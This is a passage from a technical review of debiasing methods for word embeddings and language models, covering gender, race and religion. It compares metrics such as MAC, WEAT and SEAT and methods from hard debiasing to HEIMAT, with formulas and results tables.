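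Manzini and colleagues also checked whether the vectors were still useful for three tasks: finding names in text, labelling parts of speech, and dividing sentences into phrases. Hard debiasing lowered the F-score for labelling parts of speech by 0.010 for gender, 0.012 for race and 0.035 for religion. When the team retrained the program on soft-debiased vectors, the loss for religion was only 0.010. Scores on the other two tasks rose slightly, but some of the printed gains cannot be right. For religion, a gain of 0.0103 on a score of 0.9971 would give a result above the maximum of 1. The team calls the statistical significance of many of these changes questionable. The tasks are also undemanding, since a program can label "mosque" as a noun without any information about Islam.

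Unlike the gender direction, which has a male end and a female end, a subspace for three religions has no poles. Manzini and colleagues can therefore measure the size of a word's bias component but cannot identify an extreme for each group.

They also found that stereotyped words stayed clustered together after the removal, though usually less so when they removed more directions. For "muslim", the correlation between an occupation's original bias and the number of its neighbours with the same leaning fell from 0.86 to 0.77 when they removed one direction, and to 0.72 when they removed two. For "jew", removing one direction raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80, and removing two lowered it to 0.72. Removing a third direction made little difference, which is consistent with three groups spanning two directions.

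### What MAC misses

An average across groups can hide a stereotype. If "violent" and "terrorist" lie at a mean distance of 0.8 from Muslim words and 1.2 from Christian words, and each group has the same number of words, MAC is (0.8 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.0. That value is supposed to mean no bias, yet the two words are 0.4 closer to the Muslim words. If the distance were 0.8 for both groups, MAC would be 0.8, which counts as bias, although neither group would be closer to the stereotype.

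*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* proves that MAC can both overstate and understate bias, and recommends against using it. To test various scores against known amounts of bias, the researchers fine-tuned 330 copies of BERT on sentences in which they had set the proportion of male and female pronouns for each occupation. They measured how well the scores matched those proportions. The average *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match, was about 0.4 for the WEAT score of single words, 0.1 for direct bias and close to 0 for MAC.

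They propose a replacement called SAME, which keeps the groups apart. For three groups, it takes one as a reference and subtracts its average vector from those of the other two. It adjusts the resulting directions so that they are at right angles, and then combines a target word's cosines with them:

$$\text{SAME}(w)=\sqrt{\sum_j\cos(w,b_j)^2}$$

This score is zero only if the word is equally close to every group's average, so the difference of 0.4 in the example would make it nonzero. But the BERT experiment covered only two genders, so it did not test SAME on the kind of problem that Manzini and colleagues designed MAC for.

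Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also object that MAC does not account for which stereotype belongs to which group. The distance between "quran" and "greedy" counts as much as the distance between "rabbi" and "greedy", although only the second reflects a listed stereotype. They also question whether the original score for religion, 0.859, indicates bias. It corresponds to an average cosine of 0.141, but 44% of the cosines between religious words and neutral words such as "hamburger" were further from zero.

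Their analysis of the debiased Reddit vectors compares each group word's distance from that group's own stereotypes with its distance from the other groups' stereotypes. Debiasing reversed which set was closer for "christian" and "jew" but hardly changed the relative distances for "muslim". The improvement in MAC therefore hid the failure of debiasing for "muslim", the group whose listed stereotypes include "violent" and "terrorist".

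### Shrinking directions instead of deleting them

The multiclass subspace requires a choice of *k*, and a direction just outside the cut-off remains untouched. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, avoid the cut-off by shrinking every direction in proportion to how much the attribute words vary along it. If the columns of *Z* are the vectors of *n* attribute words, the conceptor is the matrix

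$$C=\frac{1}{n}ZZ^T\left(\frac{1}{n}ZZ^T+\alpha^{-2}I\right)^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and α controls the strength. Debiasing multiplies every word in the vocabulary by *I* − *C*. Along a direction in which the attribute words have variation σ, this multiplies a word's component by

$$\frac{\alpha^{-2}}{\sigma+\alpha^{-2}}$$

With α⁻² = 0.1, a component shrinks to 10% of its size where σ is 0.9, to 50% where σ is 0.1, and only to 91% where σ is 0.01.

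The method needs no tuples, so a list can mix pronouns, names and nouns. But the formula does not subtract a midpoint, so it also shrinks whatever the listed words have in common, such as being first names.

Conceptors can also combine several word lists through an operation that corresponds to the logical "or", so one correction can cover both gender and race. If the gender conceptor shrinks a direction to 10% of its original size and the race conceptor shrinks the same direction to 50%, the combination shrinks it to about 9%.

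Karve and colleagues propose such a joint correction, but their results cover gender and race separately. On the WEAT test with European American and African American names, the effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.69 in GloVe and from 0.92 to 0.36 in BERT. In ELMo, an earlier contextual model, it went from 1.37 to −0.45, which reverses the association. In word2vec, it moved further from zero, from −0.27 to −0.55.

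### Treating gender, race and religion together

*Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* (Popović, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2020) proposed and tested two methods, HardWEAT and SoftWEAT, for correcting gender, race and religion bias at once. Both use WEAT results to select what to change.

HardWEAT finds one direction each for gender, race and religion. It averages the three, giving more weight to those with larger WEAT effects, and subtracts only this average from the neutral words. A word can therefore still lean towards one gender and one race if the two leanings cancel out in the average. The method then discards the attribute words' original positions and spaces the words evenly around circles, so that no group is closer than another to any list of stereotypes.

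HardWEAT brought every measured bias level to zero, but it sharply reduced GloVe's agreement with human similarity ratings, from 76.0 to 63.4 on one test. It also loses part of the relationship between the attribute words and the rest of the vocabulary, which could include the closeness of "mosque" to "prayer".

SoftWEAT makes smaller changes than hard debiasing, which would change "violent" and keep "islam" recognisably Islamic. It moves "islam" and its closest neighbours and leaves most other words in place. The method considers positions at right angles to the stereotypes linked to the group and chooses the one that lowers the average WEAT effect most. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how far the words move towards that position. By default, SoftWEAT acts only on associations with an effect size above 0.6.

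The table shows the average size of the WEAT effects for religion, which in this experiment meant Islam, Christianity and atheism.

| Embedding | Before | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| FastText | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| word2vec | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

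Moving the words further always reduced the bias in GloVe, but in the other two embeddings the bias fell at first and then rose. Popović and colleagues warn that moving a group away from one stereotype can bring it closer to another. For example, moving male words away from science might bring them closer to "aggressive".

SoftWEAT at full strength reduced bias more than conceptors in most comparisons, but it did not clearly preserve meaning better. On one similarity test, SoftWEAT scored 71.4, conceptors 68.7 and HardWEAT 63.4. On another test, conceptors raised GloVe's score from 40.9 to 47.4, while SoftWEAT raised it only to 42.2.

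Popović and colleagues also trained classifiers to judge whether film reviews were positive, and added a word related to Christianity or Islam to the end of each test sentence. With the original vectors, neither religion's words consistently made the judgements more negative, but the effect of the added word varied widely between classifiers. SoftWEAT with λ at only 0.1 reduced this variance in GloVe by a factor of about 5.5. This made the classifiers less sensitive to an irrelevant word, although the experiment gave no evidence of a consistent prejudice against either religion.

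### A comparison on religion

Schlender and Spanakis compared hard debiasing, conceptors and SoftWEAT on words for Christianity, Islam and Judaism. They measured bias with WEAT, MAC and relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB). RNSB uses a classifier, trained to separate positive from negative words, to estimate how negative each religion's words are. The score is zero if the estimates are the same for every religion.

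In the table, values closer to zero are better. The ConceptNet embedding draws on a database of general knowledge as well as text.

| | WEAT, word2vec | WEAT, GloVe | WEAT, ConceptNet | MAC's distance from 1, word2vec | MAC's distance from 1, GloVe | MAC's distance from 1, ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.395 | 0.676 | 0.767 | 0.118 | 0.168 | 0.005 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.001 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.006 |
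| Conceptor | 0.171 | 0.063 | 0.303 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| SoftWEAT | 0.316 | 0.410 | 0.836 | 0.078 | 0.119 | 0.014 |

Without debiasing, ConceptNet had the most bias according to WEAT and the least according to MAC. Schlender and Spanakis recommend conceptors because this method did well on WEAT, MAC and RNSB. But hard debiasing did better on both WEAT and RNSB, so the recommendation depends on MAC, which critics argue is unreliable.

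The results for hard debiasing are less impressive than they look, because equalising makes neutral words equally close to "church", "synagogue" and "mosque" by construction, which pushes WEAT scores towards zero. It affects RNSB similarly, since a classifier trained on neutralised words has no basis for distinguishing the equalised ones.

In the original word2vec embedding, RNSB's classifier was most likely to rate Islamic words as negative. Hard debiasing and SoftWEAT narrowed the gaps between religions, but conceptor debiasing had the side effect of making Islamic words the least likely to be rated negative.

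### Whether removing one bias changes another

Corrections for different biases can interfere even when each is exact. Suppose the gender direction is (1, 0), the race direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a target word is (0.5, 0.5). Removing gender leaves (0, 0.5). The projection of this vector on the race direction is (0.24, 0.32), and subtracting it leaves (−0.24, 0.18). The word now has no race component, but it has a gender component again, in the opposite direction. Removing the plane that contains both directions would avoid this, but it would also remove any other meaning in that plane.

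Biases might also be related in the text itself. *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (2022) cites a proposal from social psychology that people who reject one social group tend to reject others. If so, correcting one bias might reduce others. The paper also considers negative correlations, in which reducing one bias would increase another and make separate corrections ineffective.

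*Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes language models that were each corrected for gender, race or religious bias and then tested for all three. In the vast majority of cases the other biases did not get worse, and most fell. However, none of the corrections improved the gender score on one measure of stereotypes. Training on all three kinds of bias gave the best overall result. These findings concern generated text, so they do not rule out the geometric problem in word vectors.

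Correcting gender and race together does not address stereotypes about particular combinations, such as Black women. Kocadag and colleagues represent each combination by adding the vector of a gender word to that of a race word, or by placing the two end to end. Forty words of each kind would give 1,600 combinations. They then reduce the components for warmth and competence, and check whether this preserves neighbouring words and analogies. But the sum of "black" and "woman" contains only what the two separate vectors contribute, so it cannot represent a stereotype that text associates with Black women but not with Black people or women in general.

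### Vectors taken from language models

Newer work applies the same approach to the vectors inside language models. In *From Prejudice to Parity*, Rakshit, Singh and colleagues (2024) used models such as BERT, Llama 3 and Gemma to obtain a vector for each word in the vocabulary of a word2vec embedding trained on the Reddit text. Their method, DeepSoftDebias, keeps the two aims of soft debiasing but replaces the single linear transformation with a neural network, which can make more complex changes. The network needed only one block of layers for vectors of up to 1,024 numbers, but three for vectors of about 4,000.

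For the large version of BERT, MAC for race rose from 0.440 to 0.798 with ordinary soft debiasing and to 0.997 with DeepSoftDebias, the neural version. For religion, it rose from 0.455 to 0.745 and 0.971 respectively. But the results for RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, illustrate the weakness of MAC. Before debiasing, the score was 0.025 for gender, race and religion. That corresponds to an average cosine of 0.975, so the vectors for the listed words pointed in almost the same direction, whatever the words meant. DeepSoftDebias raised the scores to between 0.863 and 0.936, which shows that it spread the vectors out but not that it removed a stereotype.

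Rakshit and colleagues also tested the vectors on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of stereotyped sentences and contrasting versions. A score of 50 means no overall preference for the stereotype. DeepSoftDebias scored between 49.8 and 52.6, closer to 50 than most earlier methods. But the best results for different biases came from different language models, and the team had to adapt the CrowS-Pairs calculation to word vectors, which makes the comparison with earlier methods less direct. Random choices would also score about 50, but the debiased vectors' performance on ordinary language tasks changed little, which suggests they kept most of their information.

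The word lists have changed less than the models they are applied to. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) still uses triples such as black/caucasian/asian and synagogue/church/mosque. It also uses africa/america/china, which treats a country as equivalent to two continents.

Race and religion have also proved harder to correct than gender. *GRADIEND* compared debiasing methods on SEAT, a version of WEAT for sentences, and found that none significantly improved the results for race or religion. For race, the unmodified models did better on average than any debiasing method. *GRADIEND*'s own results were weaker partly because its training data for race and religion did not separate the senses of ambiguous words, such as "black" as a colour or "Christian" as a first name.

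*Multiple-Debias* (2026) swaps group words in multilingual training text and applies self-debiasing in several languages. Self-debiasing adds prompts that encourage biased text, then lowers the probability of the words those prompts made more likely. The paper reports that the combined method outperformed single-language versions on race and religion. But only one variant, which trains a small set of added inputs instead of the whole model, consistently improved on the original model for gender, race and religion.

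## Applying the two lists to models that read whole sentences

A static embedding stores one vector per word, so hard debiasing can correct the vector for "nurse" once. BERT and later language models compute a new vector for "nurse" in each sentence, at every layer, and the gender information in it depends partly on the surrounding words. In "The nurse finished his shift", the vector should record that the nurse is a man. In "The nurse finished the shift", it should not lean towards either gender. Subtracting the gender component every time would remove the stereotype, but also the information that the nurse in the first sentence is a man.

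These models do start from a table of fixed vectors, which the later layers then modify. Dev and colleagues applied linear projection to this table in 2020. As Kaneko and Bollegala point out, that method cannot modify the later layers, where the surrounding words can reintroduce the association.

Retraining a model that reads whole sentences is rarely practical. *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) estimates that one machine can retrain GloVe or word2vec within a few hours, while models like BERT take hundreds of machines several weeks. Researchers therefore mostly correct models that are already trained, which requires sentences as well as words.

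### Measuring bias with template sentences

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which May and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies WEAT to sentences. It inserts each word from the WEAT lists into a plain template such as "This is a ___", uses the model to turn each sentence into a vector, and runs the usual WEAT calculation. The templates add little meaning, so differences between the vectors should come from the inserted words.

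SEAT-6 compares male and female names on career and family words. SEAT-7 compares male and female terms on maths and the arts, and SEAT-8 compares them on science and the arts. May and colleagues added two stereotypes that WEAT lacks: the "angry Black woman" and the double bind in which people see a woman as arrogant for doing a job that men usually do.

The choice of target words still matters in the religion tests. Meade and colleagues print the lists for two tests that compare Christian words with Muslim ones. One uses WEAT's 25 pleasant words, which include "heaven", "miracle" and "paradise", and gives BERT an effect size of 1.01. The other uses general words of approval such as "joyful" and "fantastic", and gives 0.74. The religious words in the first list may account for some of its larger effect, although the unpleasant words also differ between the tests.

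SEAT scores also vary between papers. For the same base version of BERT, Kaneko and Bollegala report a SEAT-6 effect size of 1.04, Meade and colleagues 0.93, and Liang and colleagues 0.48. A likely reason is that BERT produces a vector for each word or part of a word, and researchers combine these into a sentence vector in different ways. The formula can also differ. Meade and colleagues print a version that divides by the spread of the group words' scores, while the original WEAT divides by the spread of the scores of whichever words are in X and Y. In the earlier example with four occupations, that choice changed the effect size from 1.86 to 1.31.

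### Subtracting a subspace from sentence vectors

Liang and colleagues' Sent-Debias method extends hard debiasing to sentences. It starts with tuples of attribute words, such as man/woman or synagogue/church/mosque, and searches ordinary text for sentences that contain one of them. It then swaps the word to create matching versions. For example, a line from the television series *Friends* about "the man I love" yields a second line about "the woman I love".

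The model turns every version into a vector. Sent-Debias then treats the versions of one sentence as Manzini and colleagues treated a tuple of words. It subtracts the mean of their vectors from each vector, pools the remainders from all the sentences, and uses principal component analysis to find the bias subspace. It then subtracts each new sentence vector's projection onto this subspace from the vector.

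(The main equation in the paper instead subtracts the mean of all the sentences for one group, which would cancel the average difference between groups before the analysis could find it. The version above follows the description by Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, in which the method works from differences between matched sentences.)

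The sentences came from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, *Friends* and spoken video reviews. Across the six gender tests, the average size of BERT's SEAT effects fell from 0.354 to 0.256. Estimating the subspace from simple templates instead lowered it only to 0.298. Using more sentences, or sentences from more sources, also tended to lower the effects. But one of the six effects grew in size and changed sign, from 0.108 to −0.437, and the method hardly changed the results for ELMo.

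For religion, BERT's MAC score rose from 0.035 to 0.379, where 1 is supposed to be ideal. A rise from such a low score may show only that the vectors spread out, as with the RoBERTa vectors that Rakshit and colleagues corrected. The correction also lowered BERT's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive, from 92.7% to 89.1%.

Sent-Debias has no list of target words, because people can sort a vocabulary into neutral and gendered words but can't sort an unlimited number of possible sentences. Liang and colleagues agree that a sentence such as "she gave birth to me" should keep its gender, but they couldn't list all such sentences, so they corrected every sentence. They also skipped the equalising step, because nobody could find all the sentences that contain "man" or "woman". This makes Sent-Debias closer to Dev and Phillips's linear projection than to hard debiasing. Researchers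 have to estimate the subspace again whenever they fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task).

### Training the model with both lists

Kaneko and Bollegala used the target list again in 2021, in a method that changes the model instead of correcting its output. The method trains the model to keep gender out of the vectors for target words and to preserve how it handles sentences with attribute words.

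They took feminine and masculine attribute words from Zhao and colleagues, and reused their own earlier list of stereotyped words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", as targets. In a collection of news commentary, they found 11,023 sentences with a feminine word, 42,489 with a masculine word and 34,148 with a target word. They left out any sentence with more than one attribute word or more than one target word.

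The method first gives each attribute word *a* a single vector for each layer *i* by averaging its vectors over all the sentences that contain it:

$$v_i(a)=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in\Omega(a)}E_i(a,x)$$

Here Ω(*a*) is the set of sentences containing *a*, and *E* is the vector that the model gives a word in a particular sentence. The first part of the training objective penalises the squared dot product between these averages and the vector of each target word *t* in each of its sentences:

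$$L_i=\sum_{t\in V_t}\sum_{x\in\Omega(t)}\sum_{a\in V_a}\left(v_i(a)\cdot E_i(t,x)\right)^2$$

This penalty is zero when the target word's vector is at right angles to every attribute vector. The second part covers the set *A* of sentences with attribute words. It penalises any change in the vectors of the words in those sentences, in any of the *N* layers, compared with the original model:

$$L_{reg}=\sum_{x\in A}\sum_{w\in x}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|E_i(w,x)-E_i^{orig}(w,x)\right\|^2$$

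The training minimises a weighted sum of the two:

$$L=0.2\,L_i+0.8\,L_{reg}$$

Kaneko and Bollegala chose the weights by trying values in steps of 0.1. They tuned on SEAT-6 data, so SEAT-6 is a less independent test of the result than SEAT-7 or SEAT-8.

The first penalty removes more than hard debiasing does. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "she" is (0.6, 0.8), "he" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" is (0.28, 0.96). The dot products of "nurse" with the two pronouns are 0.936 and 0.600, and the penalty is the sum of their squares, 0.876 + 0.360 = 1.236. Before rescaling, hard debiasing would change "nurse" to (0, 0.96), whose dot product with each pronoun is 0.768. The penalty for this neutral vector is still 1.180, because the method also penalises whatever "she" and "he" have in common, such as referring to people.

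Read literally, the rules for sorting sentences put "She is a nurse" in both sets, because it contains one attribute word and one target word. The first penalty would then push gender out of the vector for "nurse" while the second penalized any change to that vector.

### What happened with shuffled lists

Kaneko and Bollegala tried the first penalty on the first layer, the last layer or all layers, and on either the target word alone or every word in its sentence. Applying it to the target word alone in all layers worked best overall. As a control, they pooled the attribute and target words, drew new lists of each at random, and retrained the models.

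The table gives the average size of the SEAT-6, SEAT-7 and SEAT-8 effects, ignoring their signs, and the average score on five language tasks.

| Model | SEAT, original | SEAT, debiased | SEAT, shuffled lists | Tasks, original | Tasks, debiased | Tasks, shuffled lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
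| ALBERT | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |

BERT's SEAT-6 effect fell from 1.04 to 0.68, but different papers' figures for the original model differ by more than that. DistilBERT's average hardly changed because two effects reversed: SEAT-7 went from 0.31 to −0.83 and SEAT-8 from 0.74 to −0.66. Kaneko and Bollegala still mark only one effect as significant, down from two, apparently because the test is one-sided and does not detect reversed stereotypes.

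RoBERTa and ALBERT improved most on SEAT but did much worse on the language tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa's score fell from 71.8% to 53.8%, where guessing would give about 50%. The shuffled lists lowered scores just as much, so the choice of words was not the cause. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning.

They also tested BERT on inference by pairing a sentence about an occupation with one about a gender, such as "The doctor bought a coat" and "The woman bought a coat". Neither sentence implies or contradicts the other, so the right answer is "neutral". Net neutrality is the average probability the model assigns to "neutral". The other two columns show how often "neutral" was the most likely answer and how often its probability was at least 0.7.

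| BERT version | Net neutrality | Neutral most likely | Probability at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3 | 96.4 | 83.2 |
| Projection on the first layer | 85.5 | 97.3 | 88.3 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala's method | 87.8 | 96.8 | 89.3 |
| The same method with shuffled lists | 85.8 | 96.4 | 87.0 |

The chosen lists raised net neutrality by 5.5 points, but the shuffled lists raised it by 3.5. The shuffled lists did slightly better on this measure than the projection method, which removes an actual gender direction. BERT's SEAT results fit the same pattern, with an average effect of 0.46 for the chosen lists and 0.51 for the shuffled ones.

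Kaneko and Bollegala conclude from the SEAT results that it is "essential to carefully select the target words". The figures for RoBERTa and ALBERT support this conclusion, since the shuffled lists reduced the effects much less. The evidence for BERT is weak. The paper gives one figure per setting with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs, so the two-point advantage on the inference test could be partly chance.

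The control is also not fully random, because it contains the same gender words and occupations, and the dot product of "nurse" and "she" is the same whichever word is the target. If each word were equally likely to land on either list, about half of the pairings of a gender word with an occupation would still be split across the lists, and the training would still push those words apart. A fairer test of whether the words matter would use unrelated ones such as "hamburger" and "clock". Without that test, the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of partly applying the intended treatment from a general effect of further training.

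### Comparing techniques across gender, race and religion

Kaneko and Bollegala tested only gender. Meade and colleagues also covered race and religion in their survey, but did not include Kaneko and Bollegala's method. They compared five techniques on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. These models all date from 2018 and 2019, so the survey's results are now mainly of historical interest.

Three of the techniques use attribute words: Sent-Debias, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), and a technique that swaps the words in Wikipedia text and trains the model further on the result. The other two, dropout and self-debiasing, need no word list. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during further training. Self-debiasing changes only the probabilities of the words a model writes, not its vectors, so SEAT cannot test it.

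The table shows the results for BERT. The SEAT columns give the average effect size, and the ideal StereoSet score is again 50.

| | SEAT, gender | SEAT, race | SEAT, religion | StereoSet, gender | StereoSet, race | StereoSet, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 60.3 | 57.0 | 59.7 |
| Swapping attribute words | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| Dropout | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 60.7 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
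| INLP | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 60.3 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 59.4 | 57.8 | 58.7 |
| Self-debiasing | – | – | – | 59.3 | 54.3 | 57.3 |

INLP and Sent-Debias clearly reduced the SEAT effects for gender but barely changed those for race. On StereoSet, only self-debiasing changed the race score by more than one point. Meade and colleagues judged self-debiasing, which uses neither an attribute list nor a target list, the strongest technique overall.

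According to "An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models", a model can get a better stereotype score by becoming worse at language, because choosing at random would give the ideal score of 50. Sent-Debias lowered GPT-2's StereoSet score for gender from 62.7 to 56.1, but it more than doubled the model's perplexity, from 30.2 to 65.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. On CrowS-Pairs, which has only 105 sentence pairs on religion, the same method took GPT-2's religion score from 62.9 to 35.2, so the model preferred the less stereotyped sentence about two-thirds of the time.

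The lists may explain part of the difference between gender and the other two categories. Meade and colleagues used 57 pairs of gender words but only six triples each for race and religion. Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that such lists are too short and contain too many ambiguous words to produce varied training text.

One study swapped attribute words in Wikipedia and trained small additions to BERT on the result, leaving the original parameters fixed. For gender, the additions were less than 0.3% of the size of BERT, and the best version lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 57.3 to 51.7. For religion, every version made the score worse, and one raised it from 62.9 to 83.1.

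Swapping is also harder with three groups. In a sentence about an imam and a priest at a mosque, changing "imam" to "rabbi" means changing "mosque" to "synagogue", and "priest" must not also become "rabbi". Xie and Lukasiewicz therefore reassigned all the groups in a sentence together, which keeps the new sentence consistent but doesn't help when there are too few words to swap.

### From vectors to generated text

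In a model that writes text, researchers can apply the lists to the probabilities of words instead of to vectors. Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021), in *REDDITBIAS*, did this with DialoGPT, a conversational model trained on Reddit. (They call group words "targets" and stereotypes "attributes".) One of their methods pairs group words such as "jews" and "christians", and adds a penalty wherever one of them occurs in the training text:

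$$L_{pairs}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{(t_1,t_2)\in P_t}\left|\log\frac{\hat y_{t_1}}{\hat y_{t_2}}\right|$$

*P*ₜ is the set of pairs that include the word, and each *ŷ* is the probability that the model gives a word at that point. If one word in a pair has a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.005, the pair contributes |log 4|, or 1.39. The penalty is zero only if the two are equally likely. It applies even to sentences where one group is more likely, such as a description of people praying in a mosque. Another of their methods starts with the stereotypes and is meant to make words such as "greedy" equally distant from both groups.

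To measure bias, Barikeri and colleagues collected stereotypical Reddit comments, replaced the minority group with the majority one, and compared how well DialoGPT predicted each version. The model was significantly biased in two of five comparisons, and some debiasing methods reduced the bias without harming its conversational ability. The lists still had familiar problems, such as including "arabs" among the words for Muslims, although many Arabs are Christians and most Muslims are not Arabs.

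### The old lists in a multilingual model

*Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* applied Sent-Debias and INLP to Aya Expanse, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers used English attribute words and tested the model on CrowS-Pairs in four languages. They also tried the same corrections in a smaller shared space. They trained an autoencoder on translated TED talks to compress the model's sentence vectors to 128 numbers and place translations of the same sentence close together, then corrected the compressed vectors and expanded them again.

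The table shows how far the model's scores were from 50, averaged over gender, race and religion.

| Test language | No debiasing | Sent-Debias, original vectors | Sent-Debias, shared space | INLP, original vectors | INLP, shared space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| French | 16.9 | 16.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 10.6 |
| German | 11.4 | 11.7 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.1 | 7.8 | 16.7 | 5.8 |

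The corrections made little difference when applied directly to the model's vectors, and sometimes increased the bias. They worked much better in the shared space. However, the paper does not report results for vectors passed through the autoencoder without debiasing. Compressing the vectors discards information, which might by itself bring the scores closer to 50. The test samples were also small, with 40 sentence pairs in each.

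The researchers repeated the experiment with attribute words in the other three languages, and these lists don't clearly separate attribute words from target words. The French list includes "infirmier" and "infirmière", the male and female words for "nurse", and the German and Dutch lists have equivalents. Like the Spanish words for "nurse", these forms give the nurse's gender, so they qualify as attribute words even though "nurse" is the standard target word in English. A method that learns the gender direction from such pairs may therefore also learn something about occupations.

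### Letting the model supply the words

Two papers from 2026 replace fixed lists with words chosen for each model. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, look for the adjectives and nouns that most strongly lead a model to assume a particular group. They used GPT-4 to help find candidates, and put each one into sentences such as "The gender of this sensitive person is ___". They then calculated the entropy of the model's predictions:

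$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

If the model gives "male" and "female" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1. If it gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the entropy is 0.47. The words with the lowest entropy become the target words. For gender in Llama 3.1, the top five adjectives were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet".

This finds associations that a researcher might overlook, but a word can have low entropy because of its definition as well as because of a stereotype. The top nouns for gender include "confidante", whose spelling is traditionally feminine. The religion words include "evangelical" and "apostle", and a model that links "apostle" to Christianity has learned what the word means.

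The method then finds the numbers entering the model's final layer that contribute most to the skewed predictions, and sets them to a constant value. To find them, it raises each number in steps from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on the bias. One version gives the model stereotyped words and measures which group it predicts, and the other gives it the groups and compares which stereotyped words it predicts.

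With the first version, Llama 3.1's StereoSet score for gender fell from 77.3 to 68.8, and the model still chose a meaningful answer over an irrelevant one every time. The second version did better on sentences where the model must choose a pronoun for an occupation, reducing the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices from 25.3 percentage points to 1.0. It also raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 54.5% to 74.5% on questions where the right answer is "unknown", but lowered it from 91.2% to 89.0% on questions with enough information to answer.

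Lin and colleagues also tested the first version without the entropy step, taking the first word from each group of candidates instead. The StereoSet scores were generally further from 50. This comparison is better evidence for choosing target words carefully than Kaneko and Bollegala's shuffled lists, because it changes which words are targets and keeps the group words in their usual role.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, go further and have the model generate the group words too. Their method, HEIMAT, uses prompts to find out which groups the model associates with a situation, such as working in a hospital, and to produce related group words. It then creates prompts that differ only in the group, such as "young woman" and "young man", and trains the model to continue all *n* of them in the same way:

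$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{KL}\left(p_i\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j\right)$$

Each *p* is the model's set of probabilities for the next word after one of the prompts. *D*<sub>*KL*</sub> measures how far that set is from the average for all the prompts, so the loss is zero when the group makes no difference to the probabilities.

The table compares HEIMAT with two methods based on attribute lists, applied to Llama 2.

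| | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | StereoSet, gender | StereoSet, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 60.3 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 63.0 |
| Swapping attribute words | 58.3 | 71.4 | 64.0 | 67.2 |
| INLP | 60.4 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| HEIMAT | 54.1 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 53.2 |

Swapping attribute words made the race scores worse, and INLP barely improved them. HEIMAT brought all four scores closer to 50, and Llama 2's average on a set of language tasks fell only from 52.3 to 52.0. Results for other models were less consistent. HEIMAT took the race score of CamemBERT, a French model, from 53.0 to 41.7, which is further from 50 on the other side. After training on gender and race, BERT's religion score fell from 71.4 to 43.8, but its age score rose from 55.2 to 63.2.

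Because HEIMAT has no fixed lists, it is easier to adapt to other languages and cultures, but it also has no record of which associations to keep. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that some group associations are harmless knowledge, such as that Christians are more likely than others to be in a church. Their training objective treats these associations like stereotypes. A penalty like Kaneko and Bollegala's second one could protect the church association, but someone would first have to put "church" on a list of attribute words.

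## What is left after the attribute direction is removed

Hard debiasing puts "nurse" at the same distance from "he" as from "she", but it hardly changes the distance between "nurse" and "receptionist". If both words are stereotypically female, a program can still pick up the stereotype from their closeness alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this indirect bias but did not measure how much of it their method removed. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured it in *Lipstick on a Pig* and concluded that debiasing mostly hides gender bias.

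### What the debiased vectors still reveal

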